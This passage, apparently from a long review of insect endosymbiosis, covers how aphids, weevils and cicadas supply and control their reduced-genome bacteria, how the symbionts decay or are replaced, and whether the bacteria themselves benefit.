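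The two studies each followed a single protein into a bacterium. McCutcheon and colleagues think the total number of imported proteins is probably much higher, partly because of findings in single-celled organisms such as the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora*, which imports large numbers of its own proteins into a photosynthetic bacterium that lives inside it. Surveying the imported proteins in an insect symbiont is difficult because the bacteria live only in a tiny organ and the insect's genes are hard to alter. Researchers still do not know how proteins enter insect symbionts.

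### Membranes and missing transfer RNAs

Symbionts with genomes under 200 kb cannot make their own membranes, but electron microscopy shows that many have three. The inner two presumably descend from the original bacterial envelope, and the insect cell adds the third.

Researchers know the most about the outermost membrane. Some sap-feeding insects have extra copies of amino acid transporter genes, which seem to have specialised in symbiosis, and the insect cell places transporters in the membrane around its bacteria. Nutrients must still cross the two inner membranes, and the smallest symbionts make no transporters for these. According to McCutcheon and colleagues, it is not known how the nutrients get through.

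The membranes may grow from material supplied by the insect's mitochondria. In an October 2026 preprint, *A bacterial endosymbiont with a highly reduced genome forms extensive membrane contact sites*, Leprich, Aaron and colleagues used detailed electron microscopy to examine an entire mealybug cell containing *Tremblaya*. About 53 per cent of the cell's mitochondria touched *Tremblaya*, often with bridge-like structures between the membranes. Similar contacts elsewhere in animal cells allow fats and other small molecules to pass from one membrane to another.

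The mitochondria in contact with *Tremblaya* were larger than the others and had proportionally more internal membrane, where mitochondria produce most of their usable energy. The contacts could therefore supply energy as well as membrane material, though the images do not show anything crossing them. This fits an earlier finding by Michalik and colleagues, who saw unusually dense mitochondria in the bacteriocytes of the planthopper *Malenia bosnica*, whose *Vidania* has a genome of only 52 kb. They saw no neighbouring bacteria that could obviously supply *Vidania*'s missing proteins, which makes the insect a more likely source.

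The cicada symbiont *Hodgkinia* has only 16 transfer RNA genes and lacks genes for some of the enzymes that trim and modify transfer RNAs. *Cicada Endosymbionts Have tRNAs That Are Correctly Processed Despite Having Genomes That Do Not Encode All of the tRNA Processing Machinery* found that its transfer RNAs are still processed correctly. The cicada most likely supplies the missing enzymes, but correct processing alone doesn't show which enzymes are involved or how they enter the bacterium.

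The insect could also provide the missing synthetases, the enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNAs. Animal cells already make two sets, one for the main part of the cell and one for mitochondria, and enzymes from either set might reach the symbiont. Replacement transfer RNAs would be harder to explain, because bacterial synthetases work poorly with animal transfer RNAs. The insect may deliver them with the amino acids already attached. McCutcheon and colleagues present these as possibilities and add that nobody has found an insect that acquired a bacterial synthetase gene for its symbionts.

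Some symbionts lack the genes for up to 20 of about 50 ribosomal proteins. They might import substitutes, or their ribosomes might work with fewer proteins. A missing gene therefore does not always mean that the insect supplies its product.

Supplying a bacterium uses an insect's resources, but a smaller genome may reduce part of this demand. Ankrah, Chouaia and Douglas (2018), in *The cost of metabolic interactions in symbioses between insects and bacteria with reduced genomes*, built computer models of xylem-feeding insects and their symbionts. (Xylem sap, which carries water and minerals through plants, is even poorer in nutrients than phloem sap.) In the models, symbionts with larger genomes placed a greater metabolic demand on their hosts. Such models track exchanges of small molecules, so they are less suited to measuring the resources hosts use to make and deliver entire proteins,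 a demand that should be greatest for symbionts with the smallest genomes.

### Stopping bacteria from dividing

An insect also has to keep its bacteria from multiplying beyond what it can feed. The clearest experiments come from cereal weevils of the genus *Sitophilus*, beetles that develop inside grains. Their symbiont is a relative of *Sodalis praecaptivus* and began living in weevils quite recently. Weevils can live and reproduce without it in the laboratory, although less well, so researchers can compare insects with and without bacteria far more easily than they can with aphids.

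Login and colleagues reported in 2011 that weevil bacteriocytes produce a small protein called coleoptericin A. Insects generally use proteins of this family to kill invading bacteria. In the bacteriocytes, coleoptericin A enters the symbionts and stops them from dividing, but they keep growing and become giant filaments. Coleoptericin A binds to GroEL, the helper protein that many symbionts make in large amounts.

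The team used RNA interference to reduce the activity of the gene for coleoptericin A. The symbionts became smaller, left the bacteriocytes and spread into other tissues. The protein therefore keeps them in the bacteriocytes as well as limiting their division. This is better evidence of control than a correlation between gene activity and bacterial numbers, because the team altered the activity of one insect gene and the bacteria responded.

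The weevil also removes its bacteria when it no longer needs them. Vigneron and colleagues showed in 2014 that symbiont numbers rise sharply in young adults, which are still hardening their cuticles. The bacteria help provide phenylalanine and tyrosine, which the weevil uses to build its cuticle. The need for these cuticle ingredients may also explain why the smallest *Vidania* genomes kept the phenylalanine pathway. Once the cuticle is complete, the bacteriocytes in the weevil's gut die and digest the bacteria inside them. The symbionts in the ovaries survive and pass to the next generation.

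The timing suggests that the weevil maintains a large bacterial population only while it is useful. The weevil can then reuse the material in the dead bacteria. The elimination kills most of the symbionts but does not end their lineage, because only the bacteria in the ovaries could have had descendants in another weevil.

The weevil's symbiont was acquired recently and still has a large genome, so these results may not apply to *Buchnera*. Aphids also have a different immune system, as the pea aphid genome lacks genes central to the IMD pathway, which many insects use to switch on defences against bacteria like *Buchnera*. Losing this pathway may have helped aphids tolerate their symbiont, but the loss could equally have come after the association began.

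### How aphids limit *Buchnera*

Simonet and colleagues described in 2018 how aphid bacteriocytes die. They used electron microscopy and molecular tests to follow these cells in pea aphids through adult life. As the aphids aged, the bacteriocytes filled with bubble-like compartments that came from the endoplasmic reticulum, the cell's internal network of membranes. The cells then showed signs of stress, and their lysosomes, which contain digestive enzymes, broke down the *Buchnera*.

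This sequence differed from the known forms of cell death, including those in weevils. It increased gradually throughout adulthood, which suggests a regular process rather than accidental damage, and it could allow an aphid to reduce its bacterial population as it produces fewer offspring. Simonet and colleagues showed how *Buchnera* dies along with its host cell, but they did not block the process, so they could not tell whether older aphids benefit from it.

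Aphids also produce a group of small proteins called BCRs almost exclusively in their bacteriocytes. BCRs resemble antimicrobial proteins, so they might regulate *Buchnera* much as coleoptericin A regulates the weevil's symbiont. In *Transcriptional Reshaping of Bacteriocytes in the Aphid–Serratia Symbiosis*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how BCR activity changed when pea aphids also carried the facultative symbiont *Serratia*. They used an antibiotic to remove *Serratia* from a line of aphids, and later restored it to some of them by injecting body fluid from the original line. After more than ten generations, they compared the aphids with and without *Serratia*.

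Genes for most BCRs and for all three lysozymes, enzymes that damage bacterial cell walls, were more active in aphids with *Serratia*. Several genes normally involved in detecting bacteria or triggering immune responses were less active. Chen and colleagues interpret this pattern as a way to tolerate *Serratia* while keeping it under control. The number of *Buchnera* did not differ significantly between the groups, so if the additional BCRs restrict any bacterium, *Serratia* is the more likely target. However, the study measured gene activity, not the effects of the proteins.

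### Controlling the supply of nutrients

An aphid can also influence *Buchnera* through the nutrients it provides. Bacteriocytes need glutamine, a non-essential amino acid that serves as a source of nitrogen, and they take it from the aphid's blood-like fluid. In 2014, Price and colleagues identified the protein that carries most of this glutamine into the bacteriocytes and named it ApGLNT1.

Researchers put the gene for ApGLNT1 into frog egg cells, a standard way to test a transporter away from the many others in its original cell, and the eggs took up glutamine. ApGLNT1 also bound arginine very readily but carried little of it across the membrane, so arginine occupied the transporter and slowed glutamine uptake. Antibodies showed that ApGLNT1 sits mainly in the outer membrane of the bacteriocyte, where it can control what enters the cell.

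Arginine is one of the essential amino acids that *Buchnera* makes from materials provided by the aphid. Price and colleagues proposed a feedback loop in which surplus arginine blocks the glutamine transporter ApGLNT1, so less glutamine reaches the bacteriocyte and amino acid production falls. When the aphid uses up the arginine, the transporter is unblocked and production rises. The concentration of arginine therefore adjusts the supply, without the aphid having to detect how much each bacterium is producing.

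The frog egg experiments show how the transporter works and the antibodies show where it is, but the complete feedback loop in a living aphid is still a hypothesis. *Comparative transcriptomics of aphid species that diverged > 22 MYA reveals genes that are important for the maintenance of their symbiosis* found that ApGLNT1 has raised activity in the bacteriocytes of both the pea aphid and the green peach aphid. Its role in the symbiosis has therefore probably lasted more than 22 million years, though this does not confirm the proposed feedback.

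The aphid could also exert control through the amino acid pathways it shares with *Buchnera*. If it makes less BCAT, it will complete less leucine even if *Buchnera* continues to make the precursor. *mTOR Complex 1 Implicated in Aphid/Buchnera Host/Symbiont Integration* points to evidence that small RNA molecules in the bacteriocyte regulate BCAT. It also proposes that an aphid protein called Sestrin may detect leucine, isoleucine, valine and methionine, all of which the aphid and *Buchnera* seem to make together. The abundance of these amino acids could signal whether the cell has enough material to grow, but this proposal rests largely on the presence and sequences of the relevant genes.

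The aphid's contribution also changes with age. *The boom and bust of the aphid's essential amino acid metabolism across nymphal development* measured gene activity in bacteriocytes as young aphids grew through their four stages. The activity of the gene for the cystathionine enzyme fell about 2.8-fold between the second and third stages, and about 4.9-fold between the third and fourth. The gene for an enzyme that turns phenylalanine into tyrosine also became much less active between the last two stages.

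Other enzymes in the shared pathways did not follow the same pattern. For example, the gene for the enzyme that completes phenylalanine showed no significant change between stages. The aphid seems to regulate individual steps rather than speeding up or slowing down the pathways as a whole. *Tyrosine pathway regulation is host-mediated in the pea aphid symbiosis during late embryonic and early larval development* likewise attributes changes in tyrosine production to the aphid.

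### What influence the bacterium keeps

*Buchnera* has few of the regulator genes that *E. coli* uses, but it still has some control over its own activity. Evidence is growing that it uses small RNAs to regulate genes, according to *Natural Selection Shapes Maintenance of Orthologous sRNAs in Divergent Host-Restricted Bacterial Genomes*. Some of these RNAs occur in lineages that separated at least 65 million years ago. Sequences without a function should have changed beyond recognition or disappeared in that time, so at least some of these RNAs probably have one.

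*Buchnera* can also respond when an aphid's diet changes. The amount of leucine in plant sap varies during the day. *Buchnera* keeps its genes for the leucine branch of the pathway on a plasmid. *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid to variations in leucine demand of its host* tested pea aphids given too little or too much leucine. *Buchnera* first changed the activity of its leucine genes and later, to a smaller extent, the number of plasmids. This shows that the aphid does not directly control every step, although responding to supply does not give *Buchnera* much power over the aphid.

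In a 2016 study, Chong and Moran crossed pea aphids to separate the effects of aphid genes from those of *Buchnera*. They reported that the amount of *Buchnera* varied more than tenfold among genetically different aphid lines. All the lines had the same *Buchnera* variant, so the differences must have come largely from the aphids. Lines with more *Buchnera* also tended to reproduce more slowly, so a larger bacterial population does not necessarily benefit the aphids more.

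Having more bacteria might burden the aphid more, or aphids with some other weakness might lose control of their bacteria. The correlation does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that aphids of the same species have not all converged on one ideal number, even after more than 100 million years of living with *Buchnera*.

*Coordination of host and symbiont gene expression reveals a metabolic tug-of-war* (Smith and Moran, 2020) compared gene activity in seven aphid lines with different amounts of *Buchnera*. In several pathways for growth and for making amino acids, the activity of the aphid's genes and the bacterium's genes changed in opposite directions. Smith and Moran interpret this as a contest over resources. Opposite changes could also arise without a conflict, for instance if one partner makes more of something because the other makes less. The experiment does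 show that *Buchnera* responds differently in different hosts, so it is not completely passive.

Other microbes can also change how many *Buchnera* an aphid carries. The cotton aphid sometimes has a facultative symbiont called *Arsenophonus*. In *Arsenophonus Interacts with Buchnera to Improve Growth Performance of Aphids under Amino Acid Stress*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised these aphids on artificial diets. On a normal diet, *Arsenophonus* reduced the abundance of *Buchnera*. When the diet lacked lysine or methionine, *Arsenophonus* either no longer reduced *Buchnera* or increased it, and aphids with *Arsenophonus* grew better than those without it. The size of the *Buchnera* population thus depends on the aphid's genes, its food and the other bacteria it carries.

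## How partnerships break down and bacteria are replaced (from 2014)

Insects can make up for many of the genes their bacteria lose, but this ties them more closely to a partner that keeps deteriorating. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, called this an evolutionary "rabbit hole". An insect lineage enters it by coming to depend on an inherited bacterium and generally cannot leave.

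The dependence begins with a benefit, because bacteria that make essential amino acids allow insects to live on plant sap. The insects that took up this diet now include about 5,000 described species of aphids, 13,000 planthoppers and more than 20,000 leafhoppers. Once every aphid carries *Buchnera*, a mutation that would harm an aphid without it does no damage and can spread. Bennett and Moran think aphids have accumulated many such mutations, because aphids now need *Buchnera* for more than its nutrients. Females without the bacterium have few or no young even when their food contains enough of every nutrient.

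*Buchnera* accumulates harmful mutations through drift and Muller's ratchet. Aphids that compensate for the damage have more offspring, so selection favours extra enzymes and transporters in the bacteriocytes. Each of these can make another bacterial gene unnecessary, and that gene then decays as well.

This feedback would explain why symbionts have lost far more genes than disease-causing bacteria that also live only in hosts. Animals do not evolve to help their pathogens survive, so a pathogen has to keep the genes it needs.

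Competition among the bacteria inside one insect adds to the problem by favouring selfish mutants that multiply faster but feed the insect less, although competition between insects selects against these mutants. In the preprint *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) worked out mathematically when symbionts should evolve to exploit their hosts. They found that the balance usually favours exploitation, especially if each host cell contains many symbionts and the symbionts mutate quickly. Both conditions hold for *Buchnera*. Movement between hosts also favours exploitation, but *Buchnera* doesn't do this. Nobody has measured how much *Buchnera* exploits aphids in practice.

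Gene loss can also restrict an insect's diet. If insects feed for generations on plants rich in one amino acid, their bacteria can lose the genes for making that amino acid without causing immediate harm. The insects' descendants then cannot return to plants that contain less of it. In some aphids that live in galls, *Buchnera* has lost the pathways for certain nutrients, probably because galls enrich the sap.

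Bennett and Moran suggest that such restrictions could shrink an insect's population and eventually drive it extinct. This is difficult to test because surveys of living species include only the partnerships that survived, and an extinct insect leaves no symbiont to sequence. Bennett and Moran acknowledge that new species must often have formed faster than old ones died out, since most of these partnerships are millions of years old.

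### Heat and one missing DNA letter

The disadvantage of depending on a damaged bacterium is easiest to measure when an insect gets hot. Harmful mutations tend to make proteins less stable, and heat makes unstable proteins lose their shape. Even at normal temperatures, *Buchnera* makes as much of the helper protein GroEL as *E. coli* does during extreme heat, so it seems to have little protection in reserve.

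Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues (2007), in *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts*, discovered the deletion near *ibpA*, the heat-protection gene, by comparing laboratory lines of pea aphids. After a few hours at 35 °C, the activity of *ibpA* had increased 25-fold to 42-fold in the *Buchnera* of two lines. It had not increased significantly in another line, which had separated from one of the others only five years earlier. In that line, a run of eleven A's in front of the gene had shrunk to ten. The researchers screened the whole genome and found no other difference between *Buchnera* with and without the deletion in these closely related aphids.

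To test the deletion's effect on aphids, Dunbar and colleagues kept two-day-old insects at about 35 °C for four hours. A young aphid that falls from its plant onto hot ground may experience similar heat. Most aphids whose *Buchnera* had the deletion never reproduced, while almost all those without it did.

As adults, the heated aphids with the deletion had less than 0.1 per cent as many *Buchnera* as unheated ones, while those with the original version had about 30 per cent as many. The heated aphids with the deletion also weighed less than 40 per cent as much as unheated ones, compared with 80 per cent for those with the original version.

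The deletion was an advantage in cool conditions. At 15 °C, most aphids with it began to reproduce within 48 hours of becoming adults, while most of the others took longer. Aphids with the deletion also produced young at a higher rate at both 15 and 20 °C.

The deletion occurred in 13 per cent of the wild aphids tested. It reached about 20 per cent in some populations in the northern United States, but did not appear in samples from Arizona or Utah. If it always harmed wild aphids and persisted only because new mutations kept producing it, its frequency would be roughly the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage to the aphid. With a disadvantage of 10 per cent, a frequency of 10 per cent would require the mutation to arise in about one aphid in a hundred every generation. Cells miscopy long runs of the same letter unusually often, but Dunbar and colleagues still considered this rate implausibly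 high for a single mutation. They concluded that selection sometimes favours the deletion in the wild.

In *Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation*, Burke, Mclaughlin and colleagues found that the deletion was less common where aphids also carried facultative symbionts, both in the laboratory and in the field. They suggest that these infections cause stress, which the *ibpA* protein helps *Buchnera* withstand.

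The deletion of one letter from a bacterium's DNA can determine whether an aphid reproduces after a hot afternoon. Unlike the loss of a whole gene, the deletion may be reversible, because copying errors can lengthen a run of A's as well as shorten it.

Heat-sensitive bacteria also affect other insects. Bennett and Moran report that carpenter ants cannot tolerate more heat than their inherited symbiont, *Blochmannia*. In *Obligate bacterial endosymbionts limit thermal tolerance of insect host species*, Zhang, Leonard and colleagues (2019) compared aphid species with different heat tolerances. In heat-sensitive species, the number of *Buchnera* fell rapidly after exposure to heat, so the bacterium probably helps determine where different aphids can live.

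### Replacing one *Buchnera* with another

Moran and Yun (2015), in *Experimental replacement of an obligate insect symbiont*, used heat to remove the heat-sensitive *Buchnera* from one pea aphid line and replaced them with *Buchnera* from a line that tolerated heat better.

The transplanted bacteria also had to get into the next generation. They could do so during the short time that *Buchnera* spends outside the mother's cells on its way to an embryo. According to *Always and Forever*, UT Austin's account of the work, Moran had thought success was unlikely, but the swap worked within a few months.

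The replacement was complete, and later generations stably inherited the new *Buchnera*. The aphids tolerated heat much better than before. Since the aphid line was the same, this improvement must have come from the bacteria.

Moran and Yun's result shows that an aphid can exchange the *Buchnera* strain its ancestors carried for another. Both strains came from a single aphid species, so the result does not show that an aphid could live with the *Buchnera* of a distant relative. The original strain could not similarly switch to another host, and its line of descent in those aphids ended.

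### How one cicada symbiont becomes many

Cicadas feed on xylem sap and depend on bacteria for essential amino acids and vitamins. Most studied species carry *Sulcia*, which also lives in many leafhoppers and planthoppers, and *Hodgkinia*. In some cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages.

A split can begin when two variants of *Hodgkinia* live in the same cicadas. A mutation breaks a gene in one variant, but its cells survive because the other variant still supplies the gene's product. Later, a different gene breaks in the other variant. Neither variant then has a complete set of genes, so each depends on the other.

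A cicada that inherited only one of the two variants would lack something it needs, so selection among cicadas keeps both, although neither is better than the original bacterium. Each variant can then split again in the same way.

The number of *Hodgkinia* lineages varies widely among cicadas. *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas* (Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues, 2018) reports one lineage in *Diceroprocta* and one to six in species of *Tettigades*. *Magicicada*, the periodical cicadas that spend 13 or 17 years underground, has at least 12 and possibly dozens. For one *Magicicada* species, researchers have assembled 39 circles of *Hodgkinia* DNA and another 124 fragments, but they do not know which of these belong in the same cells, so the exact number of lineages is uncertain.

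In the most extreme cases, the genomes of all the lineages total more than 1,500 kb, over ten times the size of an unsplit *Hodgkinia* genome. Spencer, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts*, point out that the bacteria have gained no new functions. Together, the lineages have the same set of genes as the original bacterium.

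Different cicadas do not seem to be approaching the same arrangement. The most complex groups of *Hodgkinia* differ greatly in genome size and gene content, which suggests that splitting is an accident that cicadas have to cope with rather than an improvement that selection favoured.

### What the split costs the cicada

The more lineages a cicada has, the more bacteria it must put into each egg to be sure of including them all. If a lineage makes up 1 per cent of the bacteria and each egg receives 500 cells at random, about one egg in 150 will lack that lineage. With 1,000 cells, about one in 23,000 will.

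Campbell and colleagues simulated this for real cicadas. The six *Hodgkinia* lineages in *Tettigades chilensis* differ 69-fold in abundance. For every egg to receive at least one cell of each lineage, the mother would have to pass on more than 500 *Hodgkinia* cells. If an egg needed at least 50 cells of each, she would have to pass on more than 8,000. A cicada with about 30 lineages, like *Magicicada*, would need four to five times as many cells as *T. chilensis*.

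They then used a microscope to estimate how many bacteria newly laid eggs contained. *Tettigades ulnaria*, which has one lineage of *Hodgkinia*, passed on an average of about 4,900 *Hodgkinia* cells per egg, compared with about 12,000 for *T. chilensis* and about 30,000 for *Magicicada septendecim*.

The number of *Sulcia*, which has not split in this way, differed only about twofold between species. Cicadas with one *Hodgkinia* lineage had roughly equal numbers of *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia* in their eggs, while *Magicicada* eggs had 11 times as many *Hodgkinia* as *Sulcia*. A general increase in the number of bacteria therefore cannot explain the pattern.

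Genetic tests suggest that the larger numbers are enough for each egg to receive every lineage. Every *Tettigades* egg tested contained all the lineages known from its species. In *Magicicada*, every egg tested contained both gene versions used as markers, but two markers cannot show whether an egg received every lineage.

The estimates come from only five or six eggs per species, and the increase in *Hodgkinia* numbers was statistically clear only for *Magicicada*. Campbell and colleagues propose that splitting places a major burden on cicadas because they must produce and pass on the extra bacteria. This is likely, because an adult has to feed and house them, but the study did not measure whether the cicadas die sooner or lay fewer eggs as a result.

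*Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* reports similar proportions in two other species, with about 9.5 and 13 *Hodgkinia* cells for every *Sulcia* cell. Differences among their *Hodgkinia* gene sequences suggest that *Hodgkinia* has split in these species too, but this is unconfirmed.

Splitting also makes some genes scarce. In *Tettigades limbata*, one lineage makes up about 75 per cent of the *Hodgkinia* cells and another only 2 per cent. If only the rarest lineage still has a particular gene, 2 per cent of the cells must supply its product to all the others. To test whether the bacteria compensate by making more RNA from rare genes, Spencer and colleagues sequenced DNA and RNA from the bacteriomes of six cicada species. They found no such compensation, and the amount of RNA made from a gene largely reflected how many cells still had it.

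*Hodgkinia* had poor control of its genes even where it had not split into several lineages. Only one of DNA's two strands carries the instructions for a given gene's product. In a species of *Diceroprocta* with a single *Hodgkinia* lineage, 44 to 49 per cent of the RNA that matched *Hodgkinia*'s genes came from the wrong strand, compared with 13 to 16 per cent for *Sulcia* in the same insects. Splitting has therefore affected a bacterium that was already working badly. Nobody knows how the rare gene products reach all the cells that need them.

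### New bacteria beside the old ones

An insect can sometimes make up for a failing symbiont by acquiring another. Biologists call the second bacterium a co-obligate symbiont once the insect needs both. The cedar aphid's second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, lives in a separate type of bacteriocyte and still has the amino acid pathways that the aphid's *Buchnera* has lost.

At first, a new symbiont usually shares many genes with the insect's old one. Once each has lost a pathway that the other keeps, the insect needs both. The new symbiont can therefore become indispensable even if the old one could initially do everything alone.

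This has happened many times in aphids. Manzano-Marín (2023) found in *Co-obligate symbioses have repeatedly evolved across aphids* that the second bacterium and the nutrients it provides vary between aphid lineages. A few losses in *Buchnera*'s metabolism have repeatedly led to such partnerships. In some close relatives of the cedar aphid, other bacteria have replaced the second bacterium, *Serratia*.

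Another bacterium can also replace *Buchnera* altogether. *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis* reports an experiment in which pea aphids without any *Buchnera* survived and reproduced if they carried a facultative bacterium, now known as *Serratia symbiotica*. *Serratia* moved into the bacteriocytes that *Buchnera* normally occupies.

When both bacteria were present, however, *Serratia* suppressed *Buchnera*, and the aphids grew and reproduced less well. *Serratia* can therefore harm an aphid that has working *Buchnera* but help one that does not. The experiment also qualifies what the antibiotic studies had shown. A pea aphid needs a bacterium that can perform *Buchnera*'s functions, but that bacterium does not have to be *Buchnera*.

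Other insects have made such changes in nature. Bennett and Moran describe how the ancestors of sharpshooters, a group of leafhoppers, kept *Sulcia* but replaced *Nasuia* with another bacterium, *Baumannia*. *Baumannia* can make many more nutrients, which may have helped sharpshooters switch from phloem sap to the less nutritious xylem sap. Weevils acquired the symbiont *Nardonella* about 125 million years ago, and several lineages have since replaced it. The bacterium that cereal weevils control with coleoptericin A is one of these replacements.

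In one group of spittlebugs, a relative of *Sodalis* has replaced the symbiont *Zinderia*. The new bacterium lives in a different type of cell from the one that houses *Zinderia* in other spittlebugs. It probably entered these cells while *Zinderia* was still present in the insect, which would help explain how an insect can replace a bacterium it cannot live without.

Many of the newcomers may once have harmed insects. Relatives of *Sodalis* invade insect cells with machinery closely related to that of disease-causing bacteria. *Nutrient supplementation by genome-eroded Burkholderia symbionts of scale insects* describes a *Burkholderia* that became an inherited, nutrient-supplying partner, and presents it as further evidence that beneficial bacteria often descend from pathogens. The ability to enter cells and survive in them would be useful to both pathogens and beneficial partners.

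Replacements are rare compared with the formation of new insect species. They stop the decay only temporarily, because the new bacterium passes through the same narrow bottlenecks and begins to lose genes too.

### Fungi and a change of diet

Fungi have also replaced old bacterial symbionts. Several groups of cicadas have a fungus instead of *Hodgkinia*, though every cicada species examined so far still has *Sulcia*. Spencer and colleagues think that *Hodgkinia*'s poor control of its genes may partly explain why it disappears so often while *Sulcia* remains.

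Planthoppers show the same kind of replacement. Michalik and colleagues surveyed 149 species and found Hypocreales fungi in every species that lacked both *Sulcia* and *Vidania*. Many relatives of these fungi infect and kill insects. This pattern makes it very likely that fungi replaced the bacteria, but it does not show whether the bacteria failed first or the fungi pushed out bacteria that were still useful.

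An insect that no longer needs the nutrients its symbiont makes might not have to replace it. Most leafhoppers feed on sap, but those in the subfamily Typhlocybinae feed on the contents of plant cells. Some of them seem to have no ancient symbionts, and Bennett and Moran suggest that the change of diet made the bacteria unnecessary. The order of events is uncertain here too, since an insect whose symbionts were already failing would also benefit from richer food.

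If the explanation is right, Typhlocybinae are an important exception to the rabbit hole, because an insect can stop needing its bacteria even after a very long association. Aphids appear to need *Buchnera* for development as well as nutrition, which suggests that this will not always be possible.

### Turning *E. coli* into a symbiont

Researchers can use the stinkbug *Plautia stali* to study how a new partnership begins. The insect depends on bacteria of the genus *Pantoea*, which live in small pouches along its gut. The mother smears bacteria onto her eggs, and the young swallow them after hatching. Researchers can sterilise the surface of the eggs and then give the young a different bacterium.

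In 2022, Koga and colleagues reported giving such insects a strain of *E. coli* that mutates unusually fast. Within several months to a year, some lines of insects were surviving much better and had a more normal colour. The team then identified the responsible genes and found that disabling just one of them was enough to turn ordinary *E. coli* into a useful symbiont. One of these genes, *cyaA*, helps *E. coli* switch other genes on and off when its food supply changes.

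*Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* (Cai, Moriyama and colleagues, 2026) compared these *E. coli* with five natural symbionts. All the insects came from one inbred line, whose own symbiont is *Pantoea* A. The other four symbionts, *Pantoea* C to F, came from populations on islands in southwestern Japan.

| Bacterium in the insects | Insects that reached adulthood | Eggs in first 30 days as an adult | Days from adulthood to first eggs |
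|---|---|---|---|
| *Pantoea* A, the line's own symbiont | 72% | about 300 | 5–6 |
| *Pantoea* C to F, from other populations | 20–56% | about 200 | 8–10 |
| *E. coli* that evolved in stinkbugs | 57% | under 100 | over 10 |
| *E. coli* without *cyaA* | 56% | under 100 | over 10 |
| Ordinary *E. coli* | 4% | under 100 | over 10 |

Both adapted strains of *E. coli* helped about as many insects reach adulthood as the best island symbionts did, but insects with either strain laid at most a third as many eggs as those with *Pantoea* A.

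Cai and colleagues also gave newborn insects equal numbers of *Pantoea* C and *E. coli*. *Pantoea* C usually outcompeted ordinary *E. coli*, but both adapted strains usually outcompeted *Pantoea* C. A newcomer can therefore displace a symbiont inside an insect even if the insect has fewer young as a result. However, *Pantoea* C was the worst of the natural symbionts at getting these insects to adulthood, so outcompeting it is less impressive than outcompeting the line's own symbiont would be.

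These experiments show how few changes a free-living bacterium may need to become useful, but they are weaker evidence about bacteria that live inside cells. The stinkbug's symbionts live in gut pouches, outside its cells, and young insects acquire them by swallowing them. A bacterium new to an aphid has to enter the bacteriocytes, survive there and reach the embryos inside the mother. It may also have to fit into amino acid pathways that the aphid shares with *Buchnera*. Natural populations of the stinkbug carry several symbionts, including some that can grow in the laboratory, so the insect may take on new ones unusually easily.

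Whether a bacterium lives inside or outside its host's cells mainly affects how easily a new one can establish itself. The pea aphids that survived with *Serratia* are therefore better evidence than the stinkbugs with *E. coli* that one bacterium can replace another inside cells, although *Serratia* was already living in aphids and *E. coli* was new to the stinkbug. Living outside cells does not protect an inherited bacterium from later decay. Bennett and Moran cite *Ishikawaella*, which lives outside the cells of other stinkbugs but has also lost many genes.

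### Four possible outcomes

Michalik and colleagues describe four possible outcomes for an insect's partnership with a decaying bacterium. The partners may reach a new stable state in which both lineages survive, or the bacterium may go on decaying until the insect dies out as well. The insect's lineage may also continue without the bacterium, either by ceasing to need it or by replacing it.

The two smallest *Vidania* genomes may represent a stable state, as the even smaller genomes of mitochondria do. Bennett and Moran suggest that mitochondria have avoided continued deterioration mainly because host genes control how they multiply, which gives selfish mutants less opportunity to arise. *Vidania* may have moved toward similar host control by losing most of its genes for copying DNA.

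Michalik and colleagues saw signs of degeneration in some bacteriocytes of *Malenia bosnica*, whose *Vidania* has the second-smallest genome. The insects were adults, and aphid bacteriocytes also break down with age, so the damage does not necessarily mean the partnership is failing.

Michalik and colleagues cite *Hodgkinia* in *Magicicada* as an example of continuing decay, since it keeps splitting and seems to take a lot of resources to maintain. Extinction is still a prediction, because these cicadas are alive and no study has traced an insect species' extinction to the decay of its symbiont. Typhlocybinae leafhoppers may have stopped needing their bacteria.

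Replacement has the most evidence. Fungi have replaced bacteria in cicadas and planthoppers, and weevils and spittlebugs have acquired new bacteria in place of old ones. Replacement may allow an insect to use foods or habitats that it could not use with its old symbiont. But if the insect comes to depend on the new symbiont and passes it only from mother to offspring, the new symbiont's genome is likely to decay in the same way.

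## Whether the bacteria benefit (from 2014)

When an insect lineage replaces its symbiont, the lineage continues but the old bacterium's line of descent within it ends. Biologists have nevertheless usually assumed that the association is a mutualism, meaning that both species benefit while it lasts. *Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* describes aphids and *Buchnera* in this way. The bacterium supplies nutrients that the aphid's diet lacks, and the aphid houses the bacterium in benign conditions and passes it on to its offspring.

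Researchers have removed the bacteria many times to test whether the insect benefits from this exchange. Garcia and Gerardo (2014), in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*, pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether the bacteria benefit. They blamed this partly on the word "symbiosis", which de Bary used for any two species that live together but many biologists use only for beneficial relationships. Someone who knows only that the host benefits can then easily assume that the microbe does too.

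Garcia and Gerardo examined three supposed advantages for microbes of living inside a host: less competition, fewer predators and a supply of food. They found that microbes often still compete inside hosts. Mycorrhizal fungi even compete more strongly in plant roots than in the surrounding soil. Immune defences can kill microbes or limit their growth, much as predators would.

Hosts feed many of their symbionts, but the food may not help the symbionts reproduce. Rhizobia, bacteria that supply legumes with nitrogen, can make leucine, isoleucine and valine when they live on their own. Inside a root, they make much less of these amino acids and rely on the plant for them. The bacteria do not obviously benefit from this, because the plant is replacing something they could already make.

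Keeling and McCutcheon's *Endosymbiosis* (2017) extended the doubt to organelles and to nutritional symbioses such as those of aphids. A 2022 textbook chapter, also with the main title *Endosymbiosis*, cites it for the point that even the drawbacks and benefits of mitochondria depend on one's point of reference.

Dependence is poor evidence that either the host or the symbiont benefits. Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, argues that some symbionts become part of a core process in the host and so create a new need. Removing such a symbiont harms the host even if the host's ancestors did well without it. Aphids probably gained at first, because *Buchnera* allowed them to live on plant sap. The evidence that *Buchnera* benefits is mainly that it cannot live anywhere else.

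### Comparing life inside and outside

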